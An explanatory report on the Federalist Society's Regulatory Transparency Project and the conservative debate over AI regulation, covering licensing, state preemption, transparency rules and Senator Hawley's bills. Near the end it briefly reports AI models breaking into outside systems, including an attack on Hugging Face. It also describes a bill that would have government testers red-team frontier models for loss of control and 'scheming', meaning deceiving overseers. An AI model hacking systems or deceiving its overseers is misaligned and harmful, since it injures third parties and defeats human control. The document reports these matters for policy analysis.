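# The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project and the conservative debate over AI regulation

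## What was the Regulatory Transparency Project, and what did it publish on AI?

The Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) was a programme of the Federalist Society, the American network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. It published papers, podcasts and videos and held panels on the costs and benefits of regulation. In 2022 it published a paper on AI by Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who wanted few new rules. Other conservatives, most notably Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, want the government to regulate AI companies much more firmly.

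### Origins, size and end

The Federalist Society began in 1982, when student groups from Yale, Chicago, Harvard and Stanford held a joint symposium at Yale Law School. Its *2022 Annual Report* gives its founding principles as the beliefs that the state exists to preserve freedom, that the Constitution rests on the separation of powers, and that judges should say what the law is, not what it ought to be. By 2024 the Society had 211 active student chapters and 125 chapters for lawyers, and Supreme Court justices spoke at its annual dinner.

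Adam White, a legal scholar who belonged to RTP's energy and environment group, described the project's beginnings in the Washington Examiner's *The Federalist Society Convention* (2017). In 2016 the Society quietly assembled groups of lawyers and scholars, each for one field of regulation, such as health care, financial services or intellectual property. Each group would meet, pick rules it thought needed reform or repeal, argue over the alternatives and write a white paper. The first papers came out in the summer of 2017, and those White mentions covered subjects like occupational licensing and the Jones Act, a 1920 shipping law. He saw the project as targeting both old laws that nobody had the political energy to fix and sweeping new rules from federal agencies. Technology had its own group, and the Federalist Society's *Introduction to the IT & Emerging Technology Working Group* names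 Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, as its chairman.

The Society's magazine, *The Federalist Paper* (2025), lists only four staff under RTP, so most of the project's content came from outside experts. The Federalist Society's *2024 Annual Report* reports over 185 of these experts, along with 23 live events, 28 new videos and 27 new podcasts for the year. Two years earlier, the Society had reported 175 experts and more than 60 new podcast episodes.

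Neither the Society nor RTP took positions on policy. The Society attached a disclaimer to podcasts and panels, and the one on the 2022 AI paper went further, stating that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that nobody should assume each of them held every view in it. Arguments published under RTP's name are therefore those of the individuals who made them.

By November 2026, the Federalist Society was describing RTP in the past tense. On its page for *California v. EPA*, a discussion of state waivers from federal environmental rules, the Society wrote that RTP "was" a nonprofit, nonpartisan effort, but gave no date or reason for the change. The same page lists new items, including one about a September 2026 court ruling, and RTP's podcast released new episodes in early 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the work stopped or only the name was dropped. Nathan Kaczmarek, a former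 director of RTP, now oversees what the Society calls its Networks, but the Society does not say in his biography that the Networks took over RTP's work.

### The 2022 paper on algorithmic fairness

RTP released its paper on AI regulation, *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations* (Chilson and Thierer, 2022), on 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The paper warned of an "avalanche" of new mandates. Algorithmic fairness rules are laws that make firms test, audit or explain their automated systems to prevent discrimination or bias. Chilson and Thierer applied the label broadly, including to bills on privacy, child safety and social media moderation.

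In the paper, Chilson and Thierer contrasted two defaults for new technology. Permissionless innovation is the view that people should be free to introduce new technology without asking first, and that government should deal with harms as they appear. They credited it with the growth of the American digital economy. Under the precautionary principle, developers should show that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. Chilson and Thierer thought that academics and regulators were moving AI from the first default to the second. They quoted legal scholars who had proposed "unlawfulness by default" for many AI systems, or who had described a regime in which developers must show that a product is harmless, and then certify it themselves or win approval, before deploying it.

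Chilson and Thierer call this treating innovations as "guilty until proven innocent". They argue that developers would spend their time on paperwork and lobbying instead of on products. They also argue that the burden would spread far beyond advanced AI, because an algorithm is simply a set of instructions for a computer and many of the bills hardly distinguish one kind from another. The second argument is stronger, since it concerns how legislators actually draft bills. The slogan settles little, because drug companies and aircraft makers already carry the burden of proof and few people think this treats them as guilty. Whether AI developers should carry it too depends on whether the harms of a given AI system are as grave and as hard to reverse as those of a bad drug.

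The paper's evidence of the coming onslaught is mostly proposals. Its main federal example is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, which would have required larger companies to assess the impact of automated systems used in critical decisions, file the assessments with the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection agency) and mitigate likely harms. A new Bureau of Technology within the commission would have enforced it. Chilson and Thierer also cite a Stanford count of 295 mentions of AI halfway through the 2021–22 Congress, compared with 506 in the whole previous Congress. According to the same source, only 2% of the AI bills became law.

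Chilson and Thierer also warned of a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws that would raise costs for any firm selling nationwide. But several of their examples (Colorado, Maryland, Missouri, Rhode Island) were bills to set up study commissions, and Arizona's governor had vetoed another study bill. The stricter measures were a District of Columbia proposal to make businesses report and correct bias in their algorithms, a Washington State bill to ban many government uses of AI, and a California law requiring data protection assessments before a company offers a new online service that children are likely to use. The patchwork was therefore largely a forecast in 2022, though a reasonable one, since seven months later they counted over 80 state and local AI bills, pending or enacted. They did not call in the paper for Congress to override state law.

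Some of its objections are technical. Nobody can judge whether a machine-learning system is fair without the data it learned from, so a government certificate for the algorithm alone would mean nothing. Developers also release new versions weekly or even daily, and a certification step would slow them to what the authors call the speed of government. The first objection counts against certifying code before training, but much less against testing a finished system on real cases, which is what an auditor checking hiring software for bias would want to do.

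Chilson and Thierer illustrate the cost of regulation with the European Commission's own estimate for one duty under the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft. Setting up a quality management system would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 at the start and $71,400 a year afterwards. They also cite a warning from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology firms, that such sums would push smaller companies out of the market. The amounts are serious for a start-up, but Chilson and Thierer leave out that the duty applies only to providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, so the figures don't show what an ordinary software company would pay.

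Chilson and Thierer would rather rely on existing tools. People harmed by an algorithm can sue in tort or for breach of contract, or join a class action. Regulators can recall dangerous products and penalize companies for deceptive ones, and anti-discrimination law covers biased decisions whether or not software made them. Chilson and Thierer also accept audits, so long as they stay flexible and develop from the bottom up, with professional bodies, consultancies or law firms carrying them out. The weakness of this approach is that people may lack the information they need to use these remedies. A job applicant can use discrimination law against a screening program only if she learns that the program rejected her and can find out why, and the disclosure rules that Chilson and Thierer oppose are meant to provide that information.

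The paper also criticises conservative proposals, including Hawley's 2019 bill to make large technology companies prove, through external audits, that their moderation was politically unbiased, Senator John Thune's bill against algorithms that censor email, and the social media laws of Florida and Texas. Chilson and Thierer find some of the grievances understandable, citing a Pew poll in which 90% of Republicans thought it likely that social media sites censor political viewpoints. But they argue that these measures would set a dangerous precedent. If the courts let a Republican state force a platform to open its algorithms, they write, liberals will use the same power against property rights, religious freedom and corporate speech, and trial lawyers and agencies will gain from it in the meantime.

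### The 2023 essay against licensing

At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other witnesses welcomed regulation. One idea raised there was premarket licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. It is nicknamed "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator. Chilson and Thierer discussed the hearing on an RTP podcast, which the Federalist Society released soon afterwards, and then wrote an essay that also appeared as the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. The essay opens by recalling the RTP paper, but it was not an RTP publication. The Federalist Society lists it as a blog post of 5 June 2023, with no RTP label.

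The essay sets two tests for any new AI agency, the first of which is expertise. Congress creates agencies to divide labour, so a new one makes sense only if some problem calls for scarce knowledge that belongs together. Chilson and Thierer accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but they think the hard judgements concern its uses. The risks of AI in policing or transport have little in common with its risks in music or gaming, and the people who understand each field already work in dozens of agencies. They argue that an agency with power over all uses of AI would regulate the whole economy and become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

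The second test is regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Chilson and Thierer think the risk is highest when an agency writes rules for a single industry, because the agency and the established firms both dislike disruption. Companies that help design the first AI rules can impose costs on their rivals, and developers of open-source models would probably suffer. Much of this argument's force in 2023 came from the warmth between Altman and the senators.

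The two tests are in tension, though. An AI agency would fail the first by being so broad that it oversaw every industry, and the second by being so narrow that one industry captured it. A given design might fail either test, but it is harder to see how one could fail both completely.

Chilson and Thierer expected Congress to find a new agency too contentious and settle for transparency rules, such as "nutrition labels" for algorithms or compulsory audits, so they argue against those as well. They say that food labels and privacy notices have done little to change what consumers do, and that developers often cannot explain why a deep network reached a decision. Financial auditors check whether the numbers add up, but auditors of an algorithm would have to weigh privacy, safety, accuracy and other values, which have no scientifically correct ranking. Many audits would be out of date before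 they were finished. They also argue that a formal process would give opponents of AI several chances to block it and let politicians meddle with platforms that carry speech.

The essay's objection that audits are subjective also applies to the voluntary audits it recommends. The difference is that a company can dispute a bad result more easily with a consultant than with an official whose approval it needs. That is a fair reason for caution about making approval depend on an audit, but a weaker reason not to require companies to conduct audits and publish them.

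The essay proposes that, instead of requiring a licence, officials examine one use of AI at a time. They would ask who benefits, who is at risk, and how far market pressure, reputation and industry codes already address the risk. If a serious gap remained, they would expand an existing agency's powers. This approach leaves room for new rules, but it offers less where the danger comes from a model's general abilities rather than a particular use, because no existing agency would naturally be responsible for it.

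Supporters of licensing usually have those general models in mind. In 2024, Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a well-known history of the Food and Drug Administration, published a careful study of their proposal called *An FDA for AI?* They examine "approval regulation", meaning a government licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments, and they apply it only to frontier models, the most advanced ones. Much of the expertise objection no longer applies when licensing is that narrow. An office that licensed a few frontier developers would need people who can test very capable models, but it would not have to understand music and policing. The knowledge needed for that testing is close to the common core that Chilson and Thierer acknowledge.

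Carpenter and Ezell, however, think the drug model would fit AI badly if copied directly. It is hard to define the product that the regulator approves. Many of the possible harms can't be given reliable odds, the risks may spread between places, and many different actors share in building, adapting and running a model. An AI system may also change within a week, whereas a drug keeps its formula after approval. Chilson and Thierer's objection about rapid iteration therefore still applies, and is stronger than they made it. Their fear of capture also still applies, because a small group of frontier firms would face a single office, though a legislature can reduce that risk through the office's design. The expertise test holds only against an agency for all of AI. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could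 remove some of the obstacles over time.

### Podcasts and panels

RTP also covered AI in its Fourth Branch podcast, named for the idea that federal agencies are an unofficial fourth branch of government. RTP called long discussions Deep Dives, short ones Explainers, and episodes on new technology Tech Roundups. The Society also announced *Shaped*, a three-part RTP video series for 2025 on how rules affect everyday products, with Thierer as host.

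Other parts of the Society also held AI events. The practice groups, its 15 standing committees of lawyers organized by field of law, ran the Society's first conference on AI in 2024, and the student chapters arrange their own speakers. The Society's blog, which had published the licensing essay, also published a November 2023 post by Elizabeth Dorminey arguing that President Biden's executive order on AI could create monopolists.

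In the Federalist Society's 2025 podcast *Tech Roundup Episode 25*, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode, and Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, discussed whether each state should take its own approach to AI or let large states such as California and Texas lead. In *Tech Roundup Episode 26*, Frazier and Aram Gavoor of George Washington University's law school discussed the White House's recent actions on AI, with some attention to government purchasing.

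The most topical episode, *Tech Roundup Episode 27*, dealt with the moratorium. President Trump's budget bill had passed the House of Representatives with a clause that barred states from enforcing certain AI laws for ten years, and was on its way to the Senate, which later removed the clause. The moratorium was an unusual form of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject, because it would have set state rules aside without replacing them with a federal standard. According to the R Street Institute's announcement of the episode, Thierer, Frazier and Scott Babwah Brennen, a technology policy researcher at New York University, were to "discuss and debate" how lawmakers could protect consumers' privacy and safety online without slowing American progress in AI. By the time of the episode, the patchwork that Chilson and Thierer had predicted in 2022 had become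 the case for a federal bill.

After the White House announced its AI Action Plan in July 2025, RTP held a panel called *America's AI Action Plan*, which appears as Deep Dive 307 on *RTP's Fourth Branch Podcast*. The plan set out more than 90 federal actions, from faster approval of medical AI tools to revised export controls on advanced chips. Frazier moderated, and the speakers were Chilson, Mario Loyola of the Heritage Foundation, and Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator. The panel's announcement includes both supporters' arguments and critics' arguments that the plan removes guardrails, favours big technology companies, and conflicts with cuts to research. It does not attribute these arguments to particular speakers, and the line-up alone is poor evidence of who dissented. RTP did look beyond Washington's right-wing think tanks for its panellists.

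Frazier then hosted *Law for Little Tech*, a six-part series that ended in October 2025. It examined the claim that regulation weighs most heavily on "little tech", meaning start-ups and other small technology firms. One episode looked at how the venture capitalists of Sand Hill Road, in Silicon Valley, were connected to the little tech agenda. In the last, Frazier asked Kate Tummarello of Engine, a group that represents start-ups, how lawmakers might help small companies without putting larger firms or consumers at a disadvantage. This is the capture argument of 2023 with the focus on small firms instead of incumbents.

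On 13 January 2026, the Federalist Society's *RTP's Fourth Branch Podcast* released a review of the year's AI law, again with Frazier and Chilson, joined by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Frazier returned to the podcast on 6 March to discuss with Cato's Jennifer Huddleston how AI affects the debate over checking users' ages online (Cato Institute, 2026).

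## How does RTP's AI work compare with that of five think tanks?

RTP gave outside experts a place to publish and debate, and took no side itself. A think tank employs its own analysts, who testify to Congress, answer agencies' requests for comment and press for particular laws. Five think tanks are similar enough to RTP to compare: the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies; the R Street Institute, which favours free markets; the libertarian Cato Institute; the conservative Heritage Foundation; and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

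Neil Chilson testified for Abundance before a House subcommittee in April 2025, in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025). In August, Heritage's technology centre wrote to the Education Department to praise its plan to consider AI when awarding grants, in *Proposed Priority and Definitions* (Heritage Foundation, 2025). Adam Thierer testified for R Street before another House subcommittee in September, and *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for overriding state laws. That month, Cato's Jennifer Huddleston gave the Justice Department her views on harmful state technology laws in *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (Huddleston, 2025).

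### People in common

Thierer has worked for four of the five think tanks. According to his biography on the Federalist Society's website, he worked at Heritage and Cato, was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, and spent 12 years as a senior fellow at Mercatus before joining R Street, where he is now a resident senior fellow. The fifth, Abundance, employs Chilson, Thierer's co-author on the 2022 RTP paper and the 2023 essay against licensing. Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who advised Maureen Ohlhausen, an acting chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and served as the commission's chief technologist. He then held research posts at Stand Together and at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity before becoming Abundance's head of AI policy.

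Mario Loyola, who spoke on RTP's AI Action Plan panel, is Heritage's senior fellow for law, economics and technology, but according to his Federalist Society biography he has worked mostly on energy, the environment and federalism. He wrote speeches in the first Trump White House and then helped draft a policy to speed up environmental reviews of large infrastructure projects. He also teaches law at Florida International University.

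Heritage does most of its AI work in its Center for Technology and the Human Person. In June 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) named Bret Swanson, who had run a technology research firm since 2008, as the centre's director. Dean Ball, a guest on RTP's podcast in 2025, had joined as a visiting fellow in March, after working as a White House adviser on AI. At Cato, Huddleston is the senior fellow for technology policy and has also appeared on RTP's podcast. Her colleague Juan Londoño writes about frontier models.

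Mercatus is linked to RTP mainly through former Mercatus staff, including Thierer and Ball. Ball was a research fellow in Mercatus's Artificial Intelligence & Progress Project, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Dean Ball* page. Their careers are weak evidence of what Mercatus's current scholars want, so the table below covers only the other four think tanks.

Agreement between RTP's publications and those of R Street or Abundance is weak evidence of a wider consensus, because much of it is between works by the same two people, Thierer and Chilson. Huddleston is a better test, because she works elsewhere and did not write the RTP paper. Her comments to the Justice Department cite the 2023 essay to support a warning that a broad grant of power over AI could greatly expand the administrative state. But she too belongs to a small circle. In May 2026 she and Chilson were panellists at the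 Washington Legal Foundation's *From Executive Orders to Legislation* (2026), a discussion of federal preemption.

| | Federal preemption of state AI laws | Premarket licensing | Transparency duties for frontier developers | Child-safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | For | Against, but supports voluntary testing | No stated position found | Supports the White House's proposed protections |
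| **R Street** | For, with room for general state laws | Against | Open to light federal rules | Open to federal action; wants common definitions |
| **Cato** | For, preferably through Congress | Against | Largely favourable to those in a 2026 draft bill | Treats the issue as part of an older debate about online speech |
| **Heritage** | Staff in 2025 wanted federal standards first; its new director warns of a patchwork | No stated position found | Proposed in 2025 as a condition of an optional charter | For firm safeguards, including state chatbot laws |

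### How much state law should Congress override?

In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter of 28 January, 43 signatories asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Chilson signed for Abundance and Thierer for R Street, but nobody signed for Cato, Heritage or Mercatus. Several trade associations also signed, including NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association, as did Ashley Baker of the Committee for Justice, who belongs to two RTP working groups. All of them signed on behalf of their organisations.

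They repeated the patchwork argument and added that existing laws would still apply during the pause. They did not say how long the pause should last or which state laws it should cover. Leaving this out probably made it easier for 43 groups to sign, but most of the disagreement is over those two questions.

Thierer had been much more specific in September. He wanted Washington to regulate the development of AI and leave its use to the states. Congress would bar states from regulating frontier models and the companies that build them, and would leave model safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). States would also lose the power to require bias audits or impact assessments while a system is being developed. They could still punish harmful uses under general laws on fraud, discrimination or consumer protection, and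 decide how their own police and schools use AI.

The case for such a split rests on how AI reaches its users. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, points out that a company trains a model in one state and then offers it in all of them. If states set different duties, the strictest state's rules may in effect govern the whole country, although voters elsewhere never chose its legislators. Chilson was defending the legislative framework that the White House released in March, and he rejects the charge that it would give AI companies immunity. He says that ordinary tort law would survive and that states would lose only the power to create new duties for developers over harms that other people cause.

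He is right that this is narrower than immunity. But states usually create new duties because they think existing law misses something, and if Congress blocks those duties without replacing them, the gap remains. His colleague Taylor Barkley, Abundance's director of public policy, admits that the preemption language "may not be perfect" but thinks a fragmented system would be far worse.

Huddleston reaches much the same position from Cato. She supported the 2025 moratorium so that the federal debate could happen before a patchwork of state laws formed, and she wants any federal law to set a ceiling on regulation, not a floor for states to build on. Her largest figures are about privacy. She cites a projection that state privacy laws will cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032, and California's own estimate that initial compliance with its privacy law could exceed $55 billion, but her evidence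 on AI is little more than Colorado's decision to delay its law, partly because of the cost. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* counts over 1,200 AI proposals in 2025, more than 180 of which passed, but that total doesn't show how many of them conflict.

Heritage's technology staff opposed the moratorium while it was before Congress. In a June 2025 article for Fox News, which Heritage also published as *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane, 2025), Daniel Cochrane argued that states must stay free to act until a comprehensive federal framework exists. But he thought California and Colorado's approach was especially bad for small companies and open-source developers, and suggested narrow federal limits on bills like theirs.

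Two months later, after the Senate had removed the moratorium, Hodges and Cochrane (2025) proposed an alternative in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, under which Congress would let the federal government and the states issue optional "AI charters" to companies. A chartered company would get some protection from civil lawsuits if it met the issuer's conditions on matters such as transparency, child safety and ideological bias. Hodges and Cochrane compared this to company law, where a business incorporated in Delaware follows Delaware's rules on its internal affairs wherever it trades. If Elon Musk's xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose stricter rules on the issues the charter covered.

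The idea is ingenious, but it is less federalist than its title suggests. A Delaware charter mostly governs relations between a company's owners and managers, who chose to join it. A Texas AI charter would also govern what a chatbot may do to a teenager in California, though neither the teenager nor California would have a say in it. Hodges and Cochrane recognize that states might compete by offering weak rules, so they add minimum federal protections. But much would depend on how strong those protections are, and deciding that would reopen the argument over federal standards that the charters were meant to avoid.

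*You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) directly addresses the argument that any regulation helps China. Autumn Dorsey, then a visiting research associate at Heritage, wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and only then override conflicting state laws. Her main reason was trust. She argued that China can order its citizens to use AI but America has to persuade them, and that only 39% of Americans think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 83% in China. She also cited a survey in which 81% said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. This answers the argument about China, though survey answers about trust are only a rough guide to whether people will use a product. It also supports regulation in general rather than state laws in particular, since a strong federal law might satisfy the public just as well.

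The Heritage Foundation changed its emphasis in 2026, though not enough to call it a reversal. Cochrane and Dorsey had worried more about leaving people unprotected. In *Technology and the Human Person*, published three weeks after his appointment, Swanson and his colleague Jay Richards worry more about acting too soon. They blame hype for "panicked overreactions" and warn that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would destroy America's competitive edge. They are thankful that the federal system distributes power, and they endorse no preemption bill. Most of the paper surveys questions for conservatives to work on. Its first page says that nothing in it necessarily reflects Heritage's views, a disclaimer much like the ones the Federalist Society attached to RTP's work.

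This difference is among Heritage's technology staff. Loyola is a scholar of regulation, and neither his biography nor his place on an RTP panel indicates that he holds a rival position on AI.

### The president's order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, with no federal AI law expected soon, President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered excessive state regulation of AI. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could also lose federal broadband money.

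The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* welcomed the order as a partial remedy until Congress acts, but asked agencies not to use it to gain powers that Congress had not given them. The Cato Institute called the order a positive step but was less enthusiastic about the use of an executive order, because this president or the next could revoke it. Cato also had doubts about the order's directions to the Federal Trade Commission.

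R Street's welcome of Trump's order is a little awkward beside its earlier work. Thierer's 2024 testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, criticised President Biden's AI order as policy "by executive fiat" and urged Congress to reassert itself. Biden's order placed duties on developers, while Trump's was aimed at state regulators, so someone who cares mainly about the freedom to innovate can consistently prefer Trump's. That preference is harder to defend for someone who cares mainly about which branch of government makes the rules, especially where the president threatens to withhold money from states to change their laws. R Street described that threat without objecting to it.

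### Licensing, open or disguised

The argument over an "FDA for AI" resumed in May 2026, when the press reported that the White House might require companies to get government approval before releasing new models. In a newsletter that Encode reposted, Thierer repeated that he preferred to deal with harms after they appear. He added that requiring approval could violate the First Amendment, which forbids the government to demand permission before people speak. Chilson said approval would create "a false sense of security", because laboratory tests cannot cover every setting in which people will use a general-purpose technology.

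Chilson's point applies to laboratory tests in general, including the voluntary ones he supports. CAISI had just agreed to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, and Chilson approved because officials may know things about foreign adversaries that companies don't. His objection is therefore to the government's veto. The limits of testing are a better reason to keep monitoring a model after release than to skip the test. Helen Toner of Georgetown University made a stronger objection in the same newsletter. She said many of the worst risks come from how companies use their own models internally, so a barrier to release would do nothing about those risks and would delay outside experts' access to the models.

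The order that Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary AI testing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, noted a clause stating that the order authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In comments reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, Chilson praised this clause and the cut in the government's preview period from up to 90 days in an earlier draft to up to 30, though he thought significant ambiguities remained.

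The ambiguities mattered ten days later, when Anthropic announced that the government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company found the order too complex to apply selectively and suspended both models for everyone. Fable later returned with new restrictions.

Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that this was a disguised licensing system, possibly worse than an open one. He still opposes FDA-style approval, which he expects to bring regulatory capture and political favouritism. But he concedes that a process set up by Congress would at least have published reasons, technical criteria and a way to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private with officials who relied on verbal evidence. He wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear limits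 on what officials may do.

Chilson and Thierer had compared licensing with permissionless innovation. Londoño advances the argument by comparing it with an administration that already holds powers over AI companies and uses them without fixed rules. If his comparison is the realistic one, there is a free-market case for some frontier regulation, because a statute can restrain the government as well as the companies.

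### Transparency for frontier developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of such a statute, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. Independent auditors licensed by CAISI would check these documents twice a year. According to the Washington Examiner, each violation could cost a developer $1 million. States could not regulate the development of models for three years, but they could still regulate how models are used.

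The Cato Institute published a detailed and mostly favourable analysis. Cato argued that developers could still decide for themselves which risks to take, while the paper trail would help regulators decide afterwards whether a company had been negligent. It also liked the use of private auditors, who would make it harder for officials to block a disfavoured company with unfounded safety claims. Its doubts included the licensing of those auditors, which could lead to capture, and the expiry of most of the system after three years.

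Cato also questioned a division of labour between Washington and the states that closely resembles Thierer's. A company that must change a chatbot for users in California may well change it for everyone, so state rules on use can become national rules too. If so, this division would leave part of the patchwork of state laws in place, and Thierer and Chilson would have to either accept that or ask Congress to override much more state law.

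Thierer was already open to federal transparency requirements in September 2025, and the R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* also suggests that Congress consider model safety and transparency. His position has shifted since the 2023 essay, in which he and Chilson argued against compulsory disclosure and audits. He would still accept only light federal rules that pass a strict cost-benefit test. He and Cato have in effect accepted that frontier developers may have a duty to tell the public about their risks, provided that the government cannot stop a release.

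### Children's safety

Heritage's staff argue most strongly that the law must protect children from AI now. Dorsey points to chatbots that have encouraged self-harm or produced sexual content for minors, and says that overriding state laws against them without a federal replacement would leave families exposed. Hodges, in *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, rejects the view that general laws are enough: "If you want seatbelts, you must require seatbelts." Swanson and Richards are more cautious about regulation, but they also call the threats to children the most worrying and want age-appropriate limits and more power for parents.

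Chilson defends the White House framework partly because it endorses strong protections for children. Thierer, who has written about online child safety, wants federal standards bodies to help states agree on common definitions and would encourage states to try education before regulation. Huddleston is the furthest from Heritage. She regards youth safety, like privacy, as a debate that predates AI and that AI has not fundamentally changed, and she prefers narrow responses to specific applications. Libertarians worry that a rule meant for children will also restrict what adults may say and read.

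R Street approved of the December order's call for limits on preemption in child safety. So there is less disagreement than the rhetoric suggests about whether states should keep some power to protect children. Laws that protect children by changing the product are harder cases. A state that requires every chatbot to recognise a suicidal teenager is protecting children but also telling developers how to build their systems, and Thierer's division between development and use does not settle which government should decide.

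## What do conservatives who want stronger AI rules propose?

Josh Hawley wants both Congress and the states to regulate how companies build AI. In a February 2026 interview with Compact, a political magazine, he praised states that protect children from chatbots and defended state experiments as "the laboratory of democracy". He also thought that some state laws were ill-advised and that none could substitute for action by Congress. His main AI bills have Democratic co-sponsors and put him at odds with his party's leaders.

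### Hawley's bills from 2023 to 2026

Hawley was undecided about AI when Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023. He asked whether it would spread knowledge as the printing press had or be more like the atom bomb (Gizmodo, *Sen. Josh Hawley Says AI Could Be the Next Printing Press*). He was also wary of a new agency. He told the witnesses that agencies usually get captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

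Four months later he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, published a framework based on premarket licensing. An independent body would license and audit companies that made advanced general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. People could sue over harms, and AI companies would not have the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

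In 2025 Hawley pursued parts of this plan in separate bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, again with Blumenthal, would make developers submit to government testing. The AI LEAD Act, with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. The GUARD Act would keep companion chatbots away from minors and require companies to check users' ages. Hawley wrote in an opinion article, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), that companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 in April 2026. Hawley blamed pressure from tech companies for the lack of a full Senate vote.

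In September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's part in a July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, he sent Altman 16 questions and called the company's conduct "reckless". He then introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, another Connecticut Democrat, that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

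### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The main bill, which deals with testing, is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, if the system is for interstate or foreign commerce. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, so the threshold measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A smaller model with dangerous abilities could therefore stay outside the law for a long time.

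A covered developer would have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme and give the department whatever it needs for the work, which can include the model's code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make it function). Nobody could release a covered model, including as open source, without meeting both requirements. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, though the bill does not specify who would impose it.

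The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Its testers would try to break the model's safeguards with the skill of a serious attacker, then report the risks to the developer. They would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", which means deceiving the people in charge of the system. Some definitions are very loose. A system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators counts as a loss of control, so a harmless bug could qualify. The list also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, which can't be measured by testing one model.

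The bill requires developers to participate in testing, but a developer that does so may release its model even if the testers find it dangerous. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described the programme as testing and approval, although the bill does not require approval. It is unclear, however, what counts as participation. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests, and if officials decided that a developer was not participating until the tests were finished, the programme would work like a licence.

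The programme could also lead to actual licensing. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing requirements. The department would also develop options, including nationalization, for dealing with artificial superintelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and could escape their control. The bill orders officials to plan for new powers, but these would need a new law, and the programme would expire after seven years. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog on security legislation, therefore overstated its case when it called the plan a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

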